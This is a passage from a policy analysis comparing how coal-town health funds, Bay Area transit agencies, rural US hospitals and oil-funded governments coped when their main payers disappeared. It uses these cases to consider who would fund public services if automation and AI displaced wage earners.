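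A levy on output protects revenue from automation but not from a fall in sales. Pennsylvania's soft-coal output fell by 37% between 1950 and 1962, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Bituminous Coal Mining Activities 1877 to 2025*, twice the national decline. A fund that relied on Pennsylvania's coal alone would have lost revenue much faster than one that could also draw on mines elsewhere. The rate also needs regular increases to keep up with prices. A royalty of 40 cents was 9% of the average price of coal in 1965 but would have been only 6% in 1970.

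Much of the trouble came from making the levy part of a private contract. Lewis observed that the operators could end the Fund by refusing to renew the agreement. A tax, like those some people now propose on AI output, would also bind companies that had signed nothing. It would still need rules about who benefits. The Fund could have kept covering unemployed miners only by cutting everyone's benefits or persuading the operators to pay more, and members with jobs had little reason to accept lower benefits.

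### McDowell County in 2026

McDowell County had nearly 100,000 residents in 1950 and lost more than 70,000 over the next fifty years. The 2020 census counted about 19,000, and the number has probably fallen since. In 2023, 36.2% of residents were poor, the highest rate in West Virginia, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Water and sewer bills in the county are the third highest in Appalachia relative to household income.

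People who pay these bills may not get water they can use. Mountain State Spotlight (2026) spoke to Matthew Fullen, a mine engineer who lives in a hollow called Gary No. 9. He doesn't own white clothes, because washing might stain them. He said of the water, "I wouldn’t even let my dog drink it." Gary was once the centre of U.S. Steel's mining operations in the county, and the company used the county's first successful cutting and loading machines there in the early 1900s.

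The state's environmental agency estimates that the most urgent water projects in McDowell and three other coalfield counties would cost $287 million. Residents cannot pay that through their bills, and the repair money that officials have announced comes from federal and state budgets. In February 2026 the governor awarded $9.5 million for five water and sewer projects in McDowell and neighbouring Mingo County, according to Lootpress (2026). The money came from a programme for areas with abandoned mines. Annual awards of that size would take about thirty years to reach $287 million.

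Other grants have been smaller. McDowell's water projects have received about $3 million since the 2022 fiscal year through requests by its member of Congress, Rep. Miller, according to her office. The US Department of Agriculture gave $1.18 million towards replacing outdated systems in Kimball, Northfork and Keystone, according to Sen. Shelley Moore Capito's office, and that project is now complete. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Governor Morrisey Announces $145 Million Investment, Clean, Clear Water Strategy* describes a wider state plan, under which universities and regional councils will help small water systems apply for funding. Such help matters when repairs depend on grants, because a utility with few staff has to compete for each one.

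The county's public water district has a $160,000 federal grant to plan the next ten years, including how to extend its network and merge more of the county's systems. The plan covers 3,163 households and 328 businesses. As in Japan, merging could save on staff and treatment plants. But the Japanese mergers also let city customers share the cost of supplying villages, and McDowell has no prosperous city to merge with.

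## American public transport after commuters stopped paying

When office workers began working from home in spring 2020, many American transit agencies lost their best customers within weeks. A similar loss took two decades in the coal towns. Other people still needed the trains and buses, so governments replaced the lost fares with emergency money. As that money ran out, legislators and voters had to decide who would pay for the service permanently.

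### A railway and a bus network in the same cities

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) runs electric trains between San Francisco and its suburbs. AC Transit runs buses around Oakland, on the eastern side of the bay, where BART also has stations. Before the pandemic, the share of BART's costs covered by fares was more than four times the national average, according to Mission Local (2026). AC Transit relied mostly on taxes.

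| | BART before | BART now | AC Transit before | AC Transit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips a year | 118.1 million | 55.6 million | about 50 million | 40.4 million |
| Price of a trip | $4.40 | $4.98 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Share of budget from riders | 71% | 32% | 12.6% | about 7% |

The table draws on BART (2026) and AC Transit (2026), which measure slightly different things. BART's shares include parking fees and advertising, and its earlier price is fare and parking revenue divided by trips. AC Transit's prices are the adult cash fare for a local ride, including an increase scheduled for July 2026.

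AC Transit lost about a fifth of its riders and BART lost more than half, but the two agencies differed more in how much each rider had been contributing. If fares still provided 12.6% of AC Transit's $606 million budget, the agency would have about $34 million more a year. The same calculation for BART gives about $390 million.

Tax funding did not make the bus agencies financially secure, though. AC Transit has a shortfall of $41.5 million, and METRO Magazine reports that the agency drew up plans to cut service by 11.4% or 16.4%. The California State Auditor's *East Bay Transit Agencies* (2026) examined six bus agencies in the area and found that five could exhaust their reserves within one to five years, because costs are rising and fares bring in little. The auditor also found that merging the agencies probably would not help, because the combined agency would inherit their weak finances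 and the lower-paying ones might have to match AC Transit's wages.

### What the commuters had been paying for

Most of a railway's costs are fixed. According to BART, closing at 9 pm and running fewer trains at the height of the pandemic cut service by 40% but operating costs by only 12%. The agency calculated that even a 90% service cut would close less than half of its expected deficit.

The cost of each trip therefore rose sharply. In the year to June 2019, BART spent roughly $6.60 per trip and collected $4.40 in fares and parking fees, so taxes and other income covered about $2.20. The forecasts in BART's *FY27 Preliminary Operating and Capital Budget* (2026) imply a cost of about $17.30 per trip in the year to June 2027, with $5.30 coming from fares and parking and about $12 needed from other sources. Some of the increase is inflation, but most comes from spreading the costs over half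 as many trips.

Fares from people commuting at eight in the morning paid for much of the track, stations and control room that a cleaner relied on to get home at ten in the evening. Commuters also tended to pay full fare, while BART gives pensioners and disabled passengers 62.5% off.

It is debatable whether this was strictly a cross-subsidy. Fares never covered the cost of an average trip, and rush hour is expensive because a railway has to buy enough carriages and hire enough staff for a peak that lasts a few hours. If BART could have cut those costs when commuters stopped riding, their fares would mainly have covered the cost of carrying them. But it could cut few of those costs, which suggests that much of the commuters' fare money had gone towards things that all passengers use.

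The remaining passengers probably could not have made up the difference. For the year to June 2027, BART expected to collect $309 million in rail fares and run a deficit of about $375 million. To cover that deficit, fares would have had to rise by 120%, to an average of about $11, even if nobody stopped riding. More than half of BART's passengers have a vehicle, so many would have stopped.

### Who still rides

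In 2025, BART's ridership was below its pre-pandemic level by 56% on weekdays, 32% on Saturdays and 30% on Sundays. Trips to shops, airports and relatives fell much less than trips to the office.

The remaining passengers are poorer than the stereotypical rail commuter, but most of them are not poor. In a profile by BART (2026), 29% report a household income below $50,000, and 44% have no vehicle. Losing the train would inconvenience some passengers and leave others with no way to get to work. Many people who could not work from home had jobs in places such as hospitals, supermarkets and warehouses. The research group TransitCenter estimated in 2020 that 2.8 million essential workers, 36% of the country's transit commuters, normally took public transport to work.

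Remote work may not explain the whole loss. In Alameda County, which includes Oakland, public transport's share of commutes fell from 19% in 2019 to 6% in 2021 and had recovered to only 12% by 2024, according to Alameda CTC's *Alameda County Transit System 2026* (2026). These figures exclude people who work from home, so some commuters may have switched to driving. But the share would have fallen even if nobody had switched, because the office workers who left the count when they went remote were unusually likely to have taken the train.

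Fares matter a great deal to some of the remaining passengers. County Connection, one of the bus agencies in the state auditor's report, made three routes through low-income areas free in 2019. Ridership on these routes rose by between 29% and 115%, while ridership across its network fell by 20%. Passengers clearly valued the free routes, but the agency collected no fares on them.

Commuter losses did not lead to decline everywhere. Los Angeles Metro, which has a large bus network, had more than a million boardings a day in October 2026 (Linton, 2026, *Metro Ridership is Up*). Bus ridership was about the same as a year earlier. Rail ridership rose by 10.1%, partly because one line was extended and its boardings more than doubled.

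### Six years of emergency money

Congress gave transit agencies about $69.5 billion in three relief acts in 2020 and 2021. BART had received roughly $1.3 billion in federal relief by early 2022 and was spending it at $25 million a month, according to Local News Matters. At that pace, the agency expected the money to run out in 2024.

California extended the deadline by giving BART $350 million in 2023, part of a $1.1 billion package for public transport, according to SFist (2025). BART received nearly $2 billion in total from federal, state and regional sources, and its budget for the year to June 2026 used the last $315 million of this. The state then offered the region's agencies another $590 million, but as a loan.

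BART had also been cutting costs. It eliminated 672 vacant posts in 2020, shortened its trains and moved to a smaller headquarters. These savings could not replace hundreds of millions of dollars a year in fares.

To cover the months before any new tax could start, the preliminary budget proposed borrowing $98 million and postponing $68 million in contributions to retirees' health care and $52 million in capital spending. Passengers would not have noticed any of these measures in 2026, but BART acknowledged that delaying the capital spending could make trains less reliable in the long run.

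### Philadelphia took the money from repairs

In August 2025 Philadelphia's transit agency, SEPTA, cut about 20% of its service, including 32 entire bus routes, after Pennsylvania's legislature failed to agree on new funding. A judge ordered SEPTA to reverse the cuts. The state then allowed the agency to spend up to $394 million of its capital money on running costs over two years, and full service returned in September. Fares rose by 21.5%.

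Passengers therefore pay part of the bill now. The rest comes from money that would have bought new vehicles and repaired old track, so the burden falls on whoever depends on the system later. Of the three settlements, this one comes closest to the decay that the argument about automation predicts, although it happened in a state where most people had jobs and could have paid more tax.

### Illinois charged drivers and shoppers

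Chicago's transit agencies had warned of severe cuts from 2026. In October 2025 the Illinois legislature passed a funding package worth about $1.5 billion a year, and the agencies called off those cuts. More than half of the money comes from redirecting the state's sales tax on motor fuel, and most of the rest comes from raising the Chicago region's sales tax by a quarter of a percentage point.

Drivers pay the fuel tax and shoppers pay the sales tax whether or not they take a train. Redirecting existing revenue is politically easier than raising a new tax, but it leaves less for what that revenue funded before, in this case mainly roads.

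### The Bay Area voted for a sales tax

On 3 November 2026, five California counties voted on Measure RTM, a 14-year sales tax to fund public transport. Initial returns showed 61.6% in favour (KQED, *Death Spiral Averted*, 2026). The tax starts in April 2027, at 1% in San Francisco and 0.5% in the other four counties (Chinn, *Bay Area transit agencies thankful to voters for saving transit*, 2026). *'The Bay Area has spoken'* (Russell, 2026) puts the expected revenue at $980 million a year, of which BART expects about $310 million.

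San Franciscans also approved Proposition H, an annual tax on each parcel of property, to fund Muni, the city's transit agency. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Voters Approve New Muni Tax and Nearly $1 Billion In Regional Transit*, the tax should raise $177 million a year. It starts at $129 for a single-family home and $799 for a commercial property.

A household that buys $30,000 worth of taxable goods a year will pay an extra $150 in sales tax in Oakland and $300 in San Francisco. Poorer households usually spend more of what they earn, so the tax takes a larger share of their income, even though California exempts most groceries. Office workers who stopped taking the train in 2020 will help fund it again whenever they buy taxable goods.

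Voters knew what would happen if they refused. BART's contingency plan would have reduced train hours by 63% in January 2027, closed the system at 9 pm, stopped most service on two of its five lines and raised fares by 30%. Up to 15 of its 50 stations could have closed that July, and 1,200 employees would have lost their jobs. Even with these cuts, BART could not promise that trains would keep running. If it could no longer operate safely, it would have stopped carrying passengers and used its existing tax revenue to secure the empty system.

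Opponents argued that officials were exaggerating the cuts to frighten voters. After the vote, BART's general manager said the cuts would not happen (Rasmus 2026, *BART General Manager*), so nobody can now test the opponents' claim.

The legal threshold mattered as much as public support. Campaigners collected signatures to put both measures on the ballot, so each needed only a simple majority. Special taxes proposed by a local government need two-thirds of the vote, and the sales tax would have fallen about five percentage points short. There were 27 transit measures on American ballots that day, and *Bay Area transit election wins reflect national support for transit funding* (Chinn, 2026) describes big wins across the country.

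Businesses helped to pay for both campaigns. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI gave more than $5 million in total to support Proposition H, and Salesforce, Meta and Genentech contributed to the $7.5 million campaign for the regional tax. Companies with offices in the region have an interest in getting their staff to work. However, these were one-off donations, while the two taxes will collect over a billion dollars every year, much of it from households.

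BART's March forecast, which already included the new tax, still showed a deficit of $59 million in the year to June 2028, falling to about $30 million three years later.

### Would automation make trains and buses cheaper?

Labour accounts for $794 million, or 76%, of the $1,048 million in operating expenses in BART's preliminary budget, and electricity for the trains for only 6%. Replacing much of the labour with machines would lower the running cost considerably, and so lower k in the affordability formula. BART would have to cut its labour costs by 47% to eliminate the $375 million deficit without a new tax.

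*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) estimated that driverless metro lines with no staff on board can operate with 30% to 70% fewer employees. The saving in wages can be smaller, because the remaining staff may earn more. Driverless lines also cost more to build.

Cutting its labour bill by 30% would save BART $238 million a year, almost two-thirds of the deficit. A cut that large is probably optimistic for a railway that opened in 1972. Computers have controlled the speed of BART's trains from the beginning, but each train still has an operator. If BART removed the operators, it would still need its mechanics, cleaners, station agents and police officers. Its new control system will allow 30 trains an hour in each direction through the tunnel under the bay, up from 24. The extra capacity would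 have been very useful in 2019, but it helps little now that BART has lost half its passengers.

Buses may gain more from automation than trains. One operator on a BART train can serve hundreds of passengers, while a bus driver serves a few dozen at most, so drivers' wages make up more of the cost of a bus trip. Driverless buses could make quiet evening routes affordable, although someone might still have to help wheelchair users and deal with trouble on board.

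Robotaxis have removed the driver, but they have not become a substitute for cheap public transport. Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco cost an average of $19.69 a ride at the end of 2025, compared with $17.47 for Uber, according to the price-comparison company Obi. Two Waymo rides on each of 250 working days would cost $9,845 a year, about a fifth of a $50,000 income. The same number of average BART trips would cost $2,490, and the average BART trip is 15 miles, longer than most taxi rides.

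At these prices, robotaxis mainly serve people who would otherwise take an ordinary taxi or drive. Prices could fall a lot as the cars become cheaper, which would help anyone without a car but hurt BART's finances. The state auditor cites research showing that Uber and Lyft were already drawing passengers away from public transport before the pandemic. If automation made the alternatives cheap but didn't lower the cost of tunnels and stations, BART would have to spread its fixed costs over even fewer passengers.

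### The missing commuters still had wages

BART lost its commuters' fares, but the commuters kept their jobs and went on spending, so the region could recover the money from them through a sales tax. This would be much harder if they had stopped travelling because they had lost their jobs to automation, since the region would lose their fares and much of their sales tax at the same time.

BART is now more exposed to that risk. Its older sales tax was already due to raise more than fares in the year to June 2027, $327 million compared with $309 million, according to BART's *Resolution to Adopt the FY27 Budget* (2026). Once the new tax has run for a full year, the two taxes together should raise about $640 million. A 10% fall in taxable spending would then cost BART $64 million, more than doubling its expected deficit.

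The parcel tax would hold up better, because a homeowner owes $129 whether or not she has a job, and the owner of an office block owes the same even if the building houses only computers. But the vote gives little indication of whether people without wages would approve such a tax, or whether companies without commuting staff would help campaign for it.

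## Rural American hospitals that lose their insured patients

A rural hospital can lose as large a share of its revenue as BART did when commuters stopped riding, even if it treats the same number of people, because insurers pay very different prices for the same treatment. When a county's main employer closes, its former workers still need hospital care, but they lose the insurance that paid the hospital the most for treating them.

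### Who pays what

Medicare sets the prices it pays for treating older people. Each state sets Medicaid's prices for treating the poor, which are usually lower. Insurers that cover people through their jobs negotiate prices with each hospital. Patients without insurance owe the list price, but most can pay only a small part of it. A 1986 federal law requires hospitals with emergency departments to examine and stabilise anyone who arrives, even if they can't pay.

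Private insurers negotiate their prices with hospitals and pay by far the highest rates. *Prices Paid to Hospitals by Private Health Plans* (Whaley, Kerber and colleagues, 2024), the latest in a series of RAND studies, found that employers and private insurers paid 254% of what Medicare would have paid for the same services in 2022, up from 224% in 2020 (Healthcare Dive). The ratio was below 200% in Mississippi and above 300% in West Virginia (RAND).

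Hospitals explain the gap as a cross-subsidy. The American Hospital Association, their trade body, responded to the study by saying that Medicare chronically underpays (AHA, 2024), so others have to make up the difference. But Whaley and colleagues found that a hospital's share of Medicare and Medicaid patients explains very little of the variation in prices, and that its market power explains more. If they are right, some hospitals could survive on lower prices by spending less. A very small hospital has less room to cut spending. The head of one in Harper County, Oklahoma, told the Rural Health Redesign Center that it averaged only 1.5 to 2 inpatients a day but needed nurses for them around the clock.

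### The same patients with a third less revenue

A hypothetical hospital treats 10,000 patients a year at a total cost of $12.5 million. Each extra patient adds $250 in costs such as drugs and tests, and the other costs are fixed. Private insurers pay the hospital 254% of the Medicare price, which is RAND's figure.

| Insurance | Patients | Payment per patient | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 4,500 | $1,000 | $4.50 million |
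| Through a job | 2,500 | $2,540 | $6.35 million |
| Medicaid | 2,000 | $800 | $1.60 million |
| None | 1,000 | $100 | $0.10 million |
| Total | 10,000 | | $12.55 million |

A quarter of the patients, 2,500 people, bring in half the revenue, and the hospital has a surplus of $50,000. That surplus would disappear if 29 of these patients lost their jobs and moved to Medicaid. If all 2,500 did, revenue would fall to $8.2 million and the hospital would lose $4.3 million a year. If they all became uninsured instead, it would lose $6.05 million a year.

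If the 2,500 patients had left the county instead, the hospital would lose $5.68 million. Each patient on Medicaid brings in $800 and adds $250 to the hospital's costs, so the hospital is better off keeping them than losing them. Uninsured patients who pay $100 leave it worse off than if they had moved away, because they also add $250 each to its costs.

Giving everyone public insurance would not cover the hospital's costs at today's prices. If Medicare covered all 10,000 patients, the hospital would receive $10 million and be $2.5 million short, so Medicare would have to raise its prices by a quarter.

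Real rural hospitals often do worse from private insurance than the invented one. CHQPR's *Stopping the Loss of Rural Maternity Care*, from a policy centre that campaigns for higher payments, blames small maternity hospitals' losses mainly on private plans that pay less than care costs. It finds that the small maternity hospitals that avoid losses do so because private plans pay enough to cover the losses on other patients. The invented hospital would lose $1.55 million a year if private plans paid 190% of Medicare's price, even with everybody still in work. It would still be hurt if privately insured patients lost their cover, because even a plan that pays less than the average cost of $1,250 contributes far more than $250.

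Rural hospital closures often follow falling incomes and rising unemployment and bankruptcy, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A community's poverty may matter more than whether it is rural. A Harvard study in the medical journal JAMA, described in Raw Story's *Hospitals go dark in red states that thumbed their noses at Obamacare* (2026), found that urban hospitals close at about the same rate as rural ones and that closures are more likely in high-poverty communities.

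### How many hospitals and maternity units have closed

*Rural Hospital Closures*, a list kept by the University of North Carolina's Sheps Center, counts 197 rural hospitals that have stopped admitting inpatients since 2005, including 154 since 2010. Of the 154, 86 closed completely and 68 still offer some services, such as a clinic or a nursing home. The list shows 33 closures in 2019 and 2020 combined, only two in 2021, when hospitals were getting pandemic relief, five to seven in each of the next four years, and two so far in 2026.

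The recent numbers look low partly because the list leaves out rural emergency hospitals, a category Medicare introduced in 2023 for hospitals that give up inpatient care but keep an emergency room. The Sheps Center's *Rural Emergency Hospitals* lists 56 now operating. Adding them to the 20 closures since the start of 2023 gives 76 hospitals that no longer admit inpatients.

Many of those beds were seldom occupied. The first 44 hospitals to convert had together treated a little over 10,000 inpatients a year, an average of about 230 each, according to CHQPR's *Rural Hospitals at Risk of Closing*.

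Maternity units have been closing much faster than hospitals. CHQPR counts 144 rural hospitals that have stopped delivering babies since the end of 2020, and four more plan to stop by early 2027. Only 40% of rural hospitals still deliver babies. The median drive from a rural hospital without a maternity unit to a hospital with one is 37 minutes.

Closures account for less of this than the 40% suggests. *Annual Overview of Hospital-Level Changes in Obstetric Services Availability, 2010-2024* (Rural Health Research Gateway, 2026) summarises a University of Minnesota count in which 16% of rural hospitals lost their maternity service over those years and 42% never had one. The 25 rural hospitals that lost theirs between 2023 and 2024 had delivered almost 7,000 babies in 2023, or about 280 each. That is fewer than one a day, but each hospital had to keep a team on call at all hours.

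### What closure does to patients

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined areas where rural hospitals closed between 2013 and 2017. In those areas, the median distance to general inpatient care rose from 3.4 miles in 2012 to 23.9 miles in 2018.

Findings on whether hospital closures raise deaths depend on which closures researchers study. Joynt and colleagues (2015) compared Medicare patients near 195 closures with those in similar areas and found no measurable effect on mortality. Gujral and Basu (2019) studied Californian closures between 1995 and 2011, using admissions for conditions that need quick treatment, such as heart attacks, strokes and sepsis. Overall, the closures had no measurable effect on deaths, but rural closures raised them by 5.9% among admitted patients. City patients can usually reach another hospital nearby. The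 rural figure could understate the harm because it leaves out people who died before admission.

Mothers who have to travel farther to give birth may end up at a better hospital. Fischer, Royer and White (2022) studied over 400 counties that lost their maternity units and found that mothers travelled farther, but that the effects on their health and their babies' health were negligible or slightly beneficial. They attribute this to better care in the hospitals that remained. The average effect could still be small if a few women who live very far from the next unit were seriously harmed. But Kozhimannil and colleagues (2018), who analysed 4.9 million births in 1,086 rural counties, found that in counties not next to a city, the rate of premature births rose by 0.67 percentage points within a year of losing the maternity service.

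### Paying a hospital's costs instead of a price

Both hospitals on the 2026 closure list had joined schemes that pay hospitals partly for staying open. The oldest such scheme began in 1997, when Congress created the category of critical access hospitals. These have at most 25 beds and are supposed to be more than 35 miles from the next hospital, or 15 in the mountains. But states could waive the distance rule until 2006, and in 2013 the federal health department's Inspector General found that nearly two-thirds of critical access hospitals would not meet the location requirements. Medicare pays these hospitals roughly its patients' share of their actual costs.

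For the invented hospital, this would raise Medicare's payment from $4.5 million to $5.63 million, or 45% of the hospital's costs. If the 2,500 job-insured patients then moved away, Medicare patients would make up 60% of those who remained, so Medicare would pay that share of the costs and the deficit would be $3.05 million instead of $5.68 million. If the 2,500 stayed without insurance, Medicare would still pay 45% and the deficit would be $4.93 million. Cost-based payment therefore covers a larger share of the hospital's costs when job-insured patients leave, but not when they stay and lose their insurance.

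Of the 181 closures in an older Sheps count, 64 were critical access hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *State-by-state breakdown of 37 critical access hospital closures*. More than half of rural hospitals have this status, so they seem to close less often than the rest, although this may be partly because isolated communities try harder to save their only hospital. The usual objection to letting hospitals recover their costs is that they then have less reason to control them, as Rose argued about utilities.

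### A fixed payment for an emergency room

A rural emergency hospital gets a fixed sum from Medicare, over $3.4 million in 2025, plus 105% of Medicare's normal rates for outpatient care, according to HFMA, an association of health finance managers. The fixed sum doesn't depend on how many patients arrive or who insures them. If the hypothetical hospital's patients with job-based insurance moved to Medicaid, the fixed sum would cover almost four-fifths of the deficit it would then have, not counting the effect of closing its beds.

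Early results look good. The median total margin of hospitals that converted rose from −17.9% just before conversion to 7.4% just after, according to Rural Health Research Gateway's *Research Alert* (2026), though some of the figures cover less than a year. Mercy Hospital in Moundridge, Kansas, lost more than 20% on its operations in 2022 and 2023 but made 2% in 2025. Hospitals tend to convert when their finances are at their worst, so some might have recovered anyway. But *Did Rural Emergency Hospital Converters Avoid Closure* (2026) found that converted hospitals closely resembled hospitals that closed, which suggests that many would have closed if they hadn't converted.

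Of the 61 hospitals that have converted, two have closed, including one in Sturgis, Michigan, and three have switched to another category. Tribble and Leys (2026) write in *Earlier Lifeline for Rural Hospitals Faces Test Under ‘Big Beautiful’ Law* that the model is stabilising some hospitals but came too late for others.

### Pennsylvania's annual budgets

Between 2019 and 2024, Pennsylvania tried paying rural hospitals a budget set in advance, based mainly on their past revenue. Medicare, Medicaid and some private insurers each paid part of it. The budget was supposed to cover at least 75% of a hospital's revenue in the first year and 90% later, according to CMS's *Pennsylvania Rural Health Model*.

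Chatterjee and colleagues at Penn LDI compared 17 participating hospitals with 40 others in Pennsylvania and 160 in neighbouring states. Participants' margins improved by up to four or five percentage points more than the other hospitals' did, but the difference was not always statistically significant. Their cash reserves and the cost of treating patients who could not pay hardly changed. Chatterjee told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the programme was neither a resounding success nor a resounding failure.

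Part of the trouble was that the budgets were not fully fixed. Medicare paid hospitals every two weeks, which they liked, but later adjusted the total if patients had gone elsewhere. NORC's *Pennsylvania Rural Health Model (PARHM)* (2024), the official evaluation, found that hospitals held back from investing because they might have to return some of the money. The state had promised to save Medicare $35 million, but the programme missed its savings targets. Bradford Regional Medical Center, which took part, stopped admitting inpatients in 2026.

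CHQPR proposes paying for maternity care in a similar way. Each insurer would pay a regular amount for every woman aged 15 to 44 whom it covers near the hospital, plus a small fee for each birth. If an on-call team costs $2 million a year and 2,000 insured women live nearby, insurers would pay $1,000 a year for each woman. This protects the unit in a year with few births. But if half the women lose their insurance, insurers would have to pay $2,000 for each of the rest. A budget that private insurers help to fund has the same weakness, because an insurer has little reason to keep paying for a town where it no longer has customers.

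### Medicaid cuts and the rural health fund

In July 2025 Congress passed a law that was projected to cut federal Medicaid spending by $911 billion over ten years, including $137 billion in rural areas, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025). The same law created a fund that gives states $10 billion a year for five years to improve rural health care. Even if hospitals received all $50 billion, it would replace little more than a third of the rural cut.

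The money is also poorly targeted. Half of it goes to the states in equal shares of $100 million a year (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Rhode Island has one rural hospital and Texas has 159, by CHQPR's count, yet the states' first awards ranged only from $147 million to $281 million, according to HHS's *CMS Announces $50 Billion in Awards to Strengthen Rural Health* (2025).

Many states are using money from the Rural Health Transformation Program to help hospitals shrink their inpatient care, because states could lose funding if they tried something unproven that failed (Brady, 2026, *The $50B rural health transformation fund is pushing many hospitals to shrink*). States must report their progress to the federal government but need not publish the reports (Zionts, 2026, *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say*), so it is hard for outsiders to tell what the first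 $10 billion bought.

The second year's awards came in November 2026, nine days late, and most changed by less than 2%. Eighteen Democrats in Congress complained that the fund does too little to protect the hospitals most likely to close (Tribble, 2026, *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards*).

Two closures in 2026 are weak evidence of the law's effects, because many of its cuts have yet to start. The American Hospital Association estimates that the cuts put more than 300 rural hospitals at risk of closing (Scheetz, 2026, *Medicaid cuts put 300+ rural hospitals at risk of closure*), though the association has an obvious interest in a high number.

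From January 2027, many adults will have to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep Medicaid, so someone who loses a job to automation could lose both job-based insurance and Medicaid. The invented hospital's deficit would be $6.05 million if its patients lost both, compared with $4.3 million if they lost only job-based insurance. States can ask to exempt counties with high unemployment, but the official unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

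### What AI and remote care could replace

Much routine care doesn't need a local building. At Sandhills Medical, which runs clinics in South Carolina, 42% of patients manage high blood pressure and 21% manage diabetes (Printz, 2026, *The hospitals treating America's heartland are in danger of closing*). An AI system or a distant doctor could review their readings and adjust their medicines, while a local nurse or pharmacist took blood samples. This would most help people without cars, for whom a clinic half an hour away "might as well be on the moon," according to Sandhills' chief executive.

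Emergency care is harder to provide remotely. A remote neurologist or software can decide whether a stroke patient should get a clot-dissolving drug, but someone nearby has to scan the patient's brain and inject the drug within a few hours. Surgery and most births also need a staffed site. CHQPR says deliveries require a doctor who can perform a caesarean, someone to assist at ordinary births, trained nurses and an anaesthetist, all available day and night. It thinks remote specialists could support such a team but not replace it.

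Kiowa County Press' *‘Expensive and complicated’: Most rural hospitals no longer deliver babies* describes an early birth in the emergency room of the hospital in Thomasville, Alabama. Nurses improvised to keep the mother and baby alive until specialists arrived by ambulance from a distant hospital, and both survived. The Thomasville hospital closed in 2024, leaving no services, according to the Sheps list.

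Remote care could also make it harder to keep an emergency room open. *Rural Hospital Closures* (Rural Health Research Gateway, 2023) reports that the typical rural hospital earned nearly three-quarters of its revenue from outpatients in 2019. If the invented hospital lost 2,000 average patients to an online service, its revenue would fall by $2.5 million and its costs by only $500,000. The patients might get cheaper and better routine care, but the hospital would have to find another $2 million a year to stay open for emergencies such as heart attacks.

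## Governments that live on oil instead of taxes on residents

When residents or employers stopped paying in Hokkaido, the Bay Area and rural America, governments covered much of the gap, mostly by taxing other people's wages and spending. Oil states show how a government treats its residents when it hardly needs their taxes. Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a state that lives mainly on income from a resource. Drago and Laine, who model their "intelligence curse" on such states, put oil's share of government revenue at about 75% in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes brought in an average of only 11.5% of government revenue in 2022, so most of these governments are far from living on taxes from AI companies.

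### What rentier-state theory predicts

The economist Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states in a 1970 essay on Iran, and writers such as Hazem Beblawi and Michael Ross later developed the idea. Oil money weakens a government's financial reason to invest in its residents, as Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to do. Oil money also gives residents less reason to ask how the government spends it, because they did not pay it in taxes.

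A government that lives on oil may still maintain its sewers. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote at length, point out that some theorists expect rulers to buy loyalty with generous welfare, while others expect a small elite to keep the money. The theory is clearer about residents losing control over the government than about what the government will then build.

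Comparing countries cannot easily settle the question, because oil states also differ from other states in their history, neighbours and rulers. Studies of towns within one country are more informative, since the towns share national laws and institutions.

### Brazilian towns that got royalties from distant rigs

*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared 31 coastal areas of Brazil whose only oil was offshore with 156 that had none. Petrobras, the national oil company, pays close to 10% of the value of its output in royalties, and municipalities receive about 30% of that. Part of each municipality's payment depends on what share of an oilfield lies within its boundaries when they are extended out to sea.

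How much oil a town is credited with therefore depends on geology and the shape of the coast. The rigs are many miles out, and their supply ships use a handful of large ports, often in other towns, so the oil brought money to the town hall but had almost no effect on the rest of the local economy. This let the researchers use oil output to isolate the part of a council's revenue that came from oil. After adjusting for geography, they also found that in 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries, areas that later had more oil were slightly poorer but did not differ in literacy, housing, or water and sewer connections.

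A council that received an extra R$100 per resident from oil in 2000, about a fifth of average municipal revenue, reported spending R$82 of it on average. The table compares the main spending items with changes shown in the census and administrative records. The percentages are calculated from the study's averages.

| Budget item | Extra spending reported per resident | Increase over average spending | Change in services |
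|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | R$17.80 | 33% | More rubbish collection, but no clear change in water or sewer connections and more people in favelas |
| Education and culture | R$13.80 | 11% | About 3% more teachers and 4% more classrooms by 2005 |
| Transport | R$12.50 | 53% | No increase in paved municipal roads |
| Health and sanitation | R$10.60 | 15% | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
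| Payments to households | R$5.40 | 23% | No increase in the payments households received |

Average household income did not rise either, although the poorest fifth of households gained about R$9 per person. The population did not grow, so the benefits were not spread among more people. Caselli and Michaels suspect that mayors and their associates stole much of the money or spent it on winning votes. In Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, the authorities accused senior officials in 2008 of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. In an earlier version of the study, Caselli and Michaels (2009) found that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors. Voters may not have known how much oil money their local governments received. In a 2004 survey in Campos, 66% of respondents underestimated the town's monthly oil income.

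The estimates are imprecise, though. The margin of error for mains water is about three percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Two areas supply much of the evidence, and without them the results become very uncertain. Ordinary revenue also did little to improve housing and infrastructure in the same data, so the waste might have nothing to do with oil.

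### Taxes built classrooms, but grants did not

Testing whether the source of the money matters requires comparing oil or grant income with taxes. In *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, Gadenne (2016) compared federal grants, rather than oil royalties, with local taxes in Brazilian municipalities. Councils can use these grants as freely as their own taxes.

Councils raised the tax money through a programme in which the national development bank lent them money to modernise their tax offices. They updated property registers, improved audits and made taxes easier to pay. Councils that join such a programme may be better run than others, so comparing them with the rest could mislead. But after applying, councils waited from a couple of months to four years for their first loan, mainly because of bank delays, and tax revenue and schools improved only after the loan arrived. If motivated mayors alone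 had caused the improvement, it should have started around the time they applied.

Federal grants rise in steps at population thresholds. A town that grows just past a threshold receives about R$12 to R$14 more per resident, though little else about it has changed. Gadenne followed towns as they crossed 14 of these thresholds.

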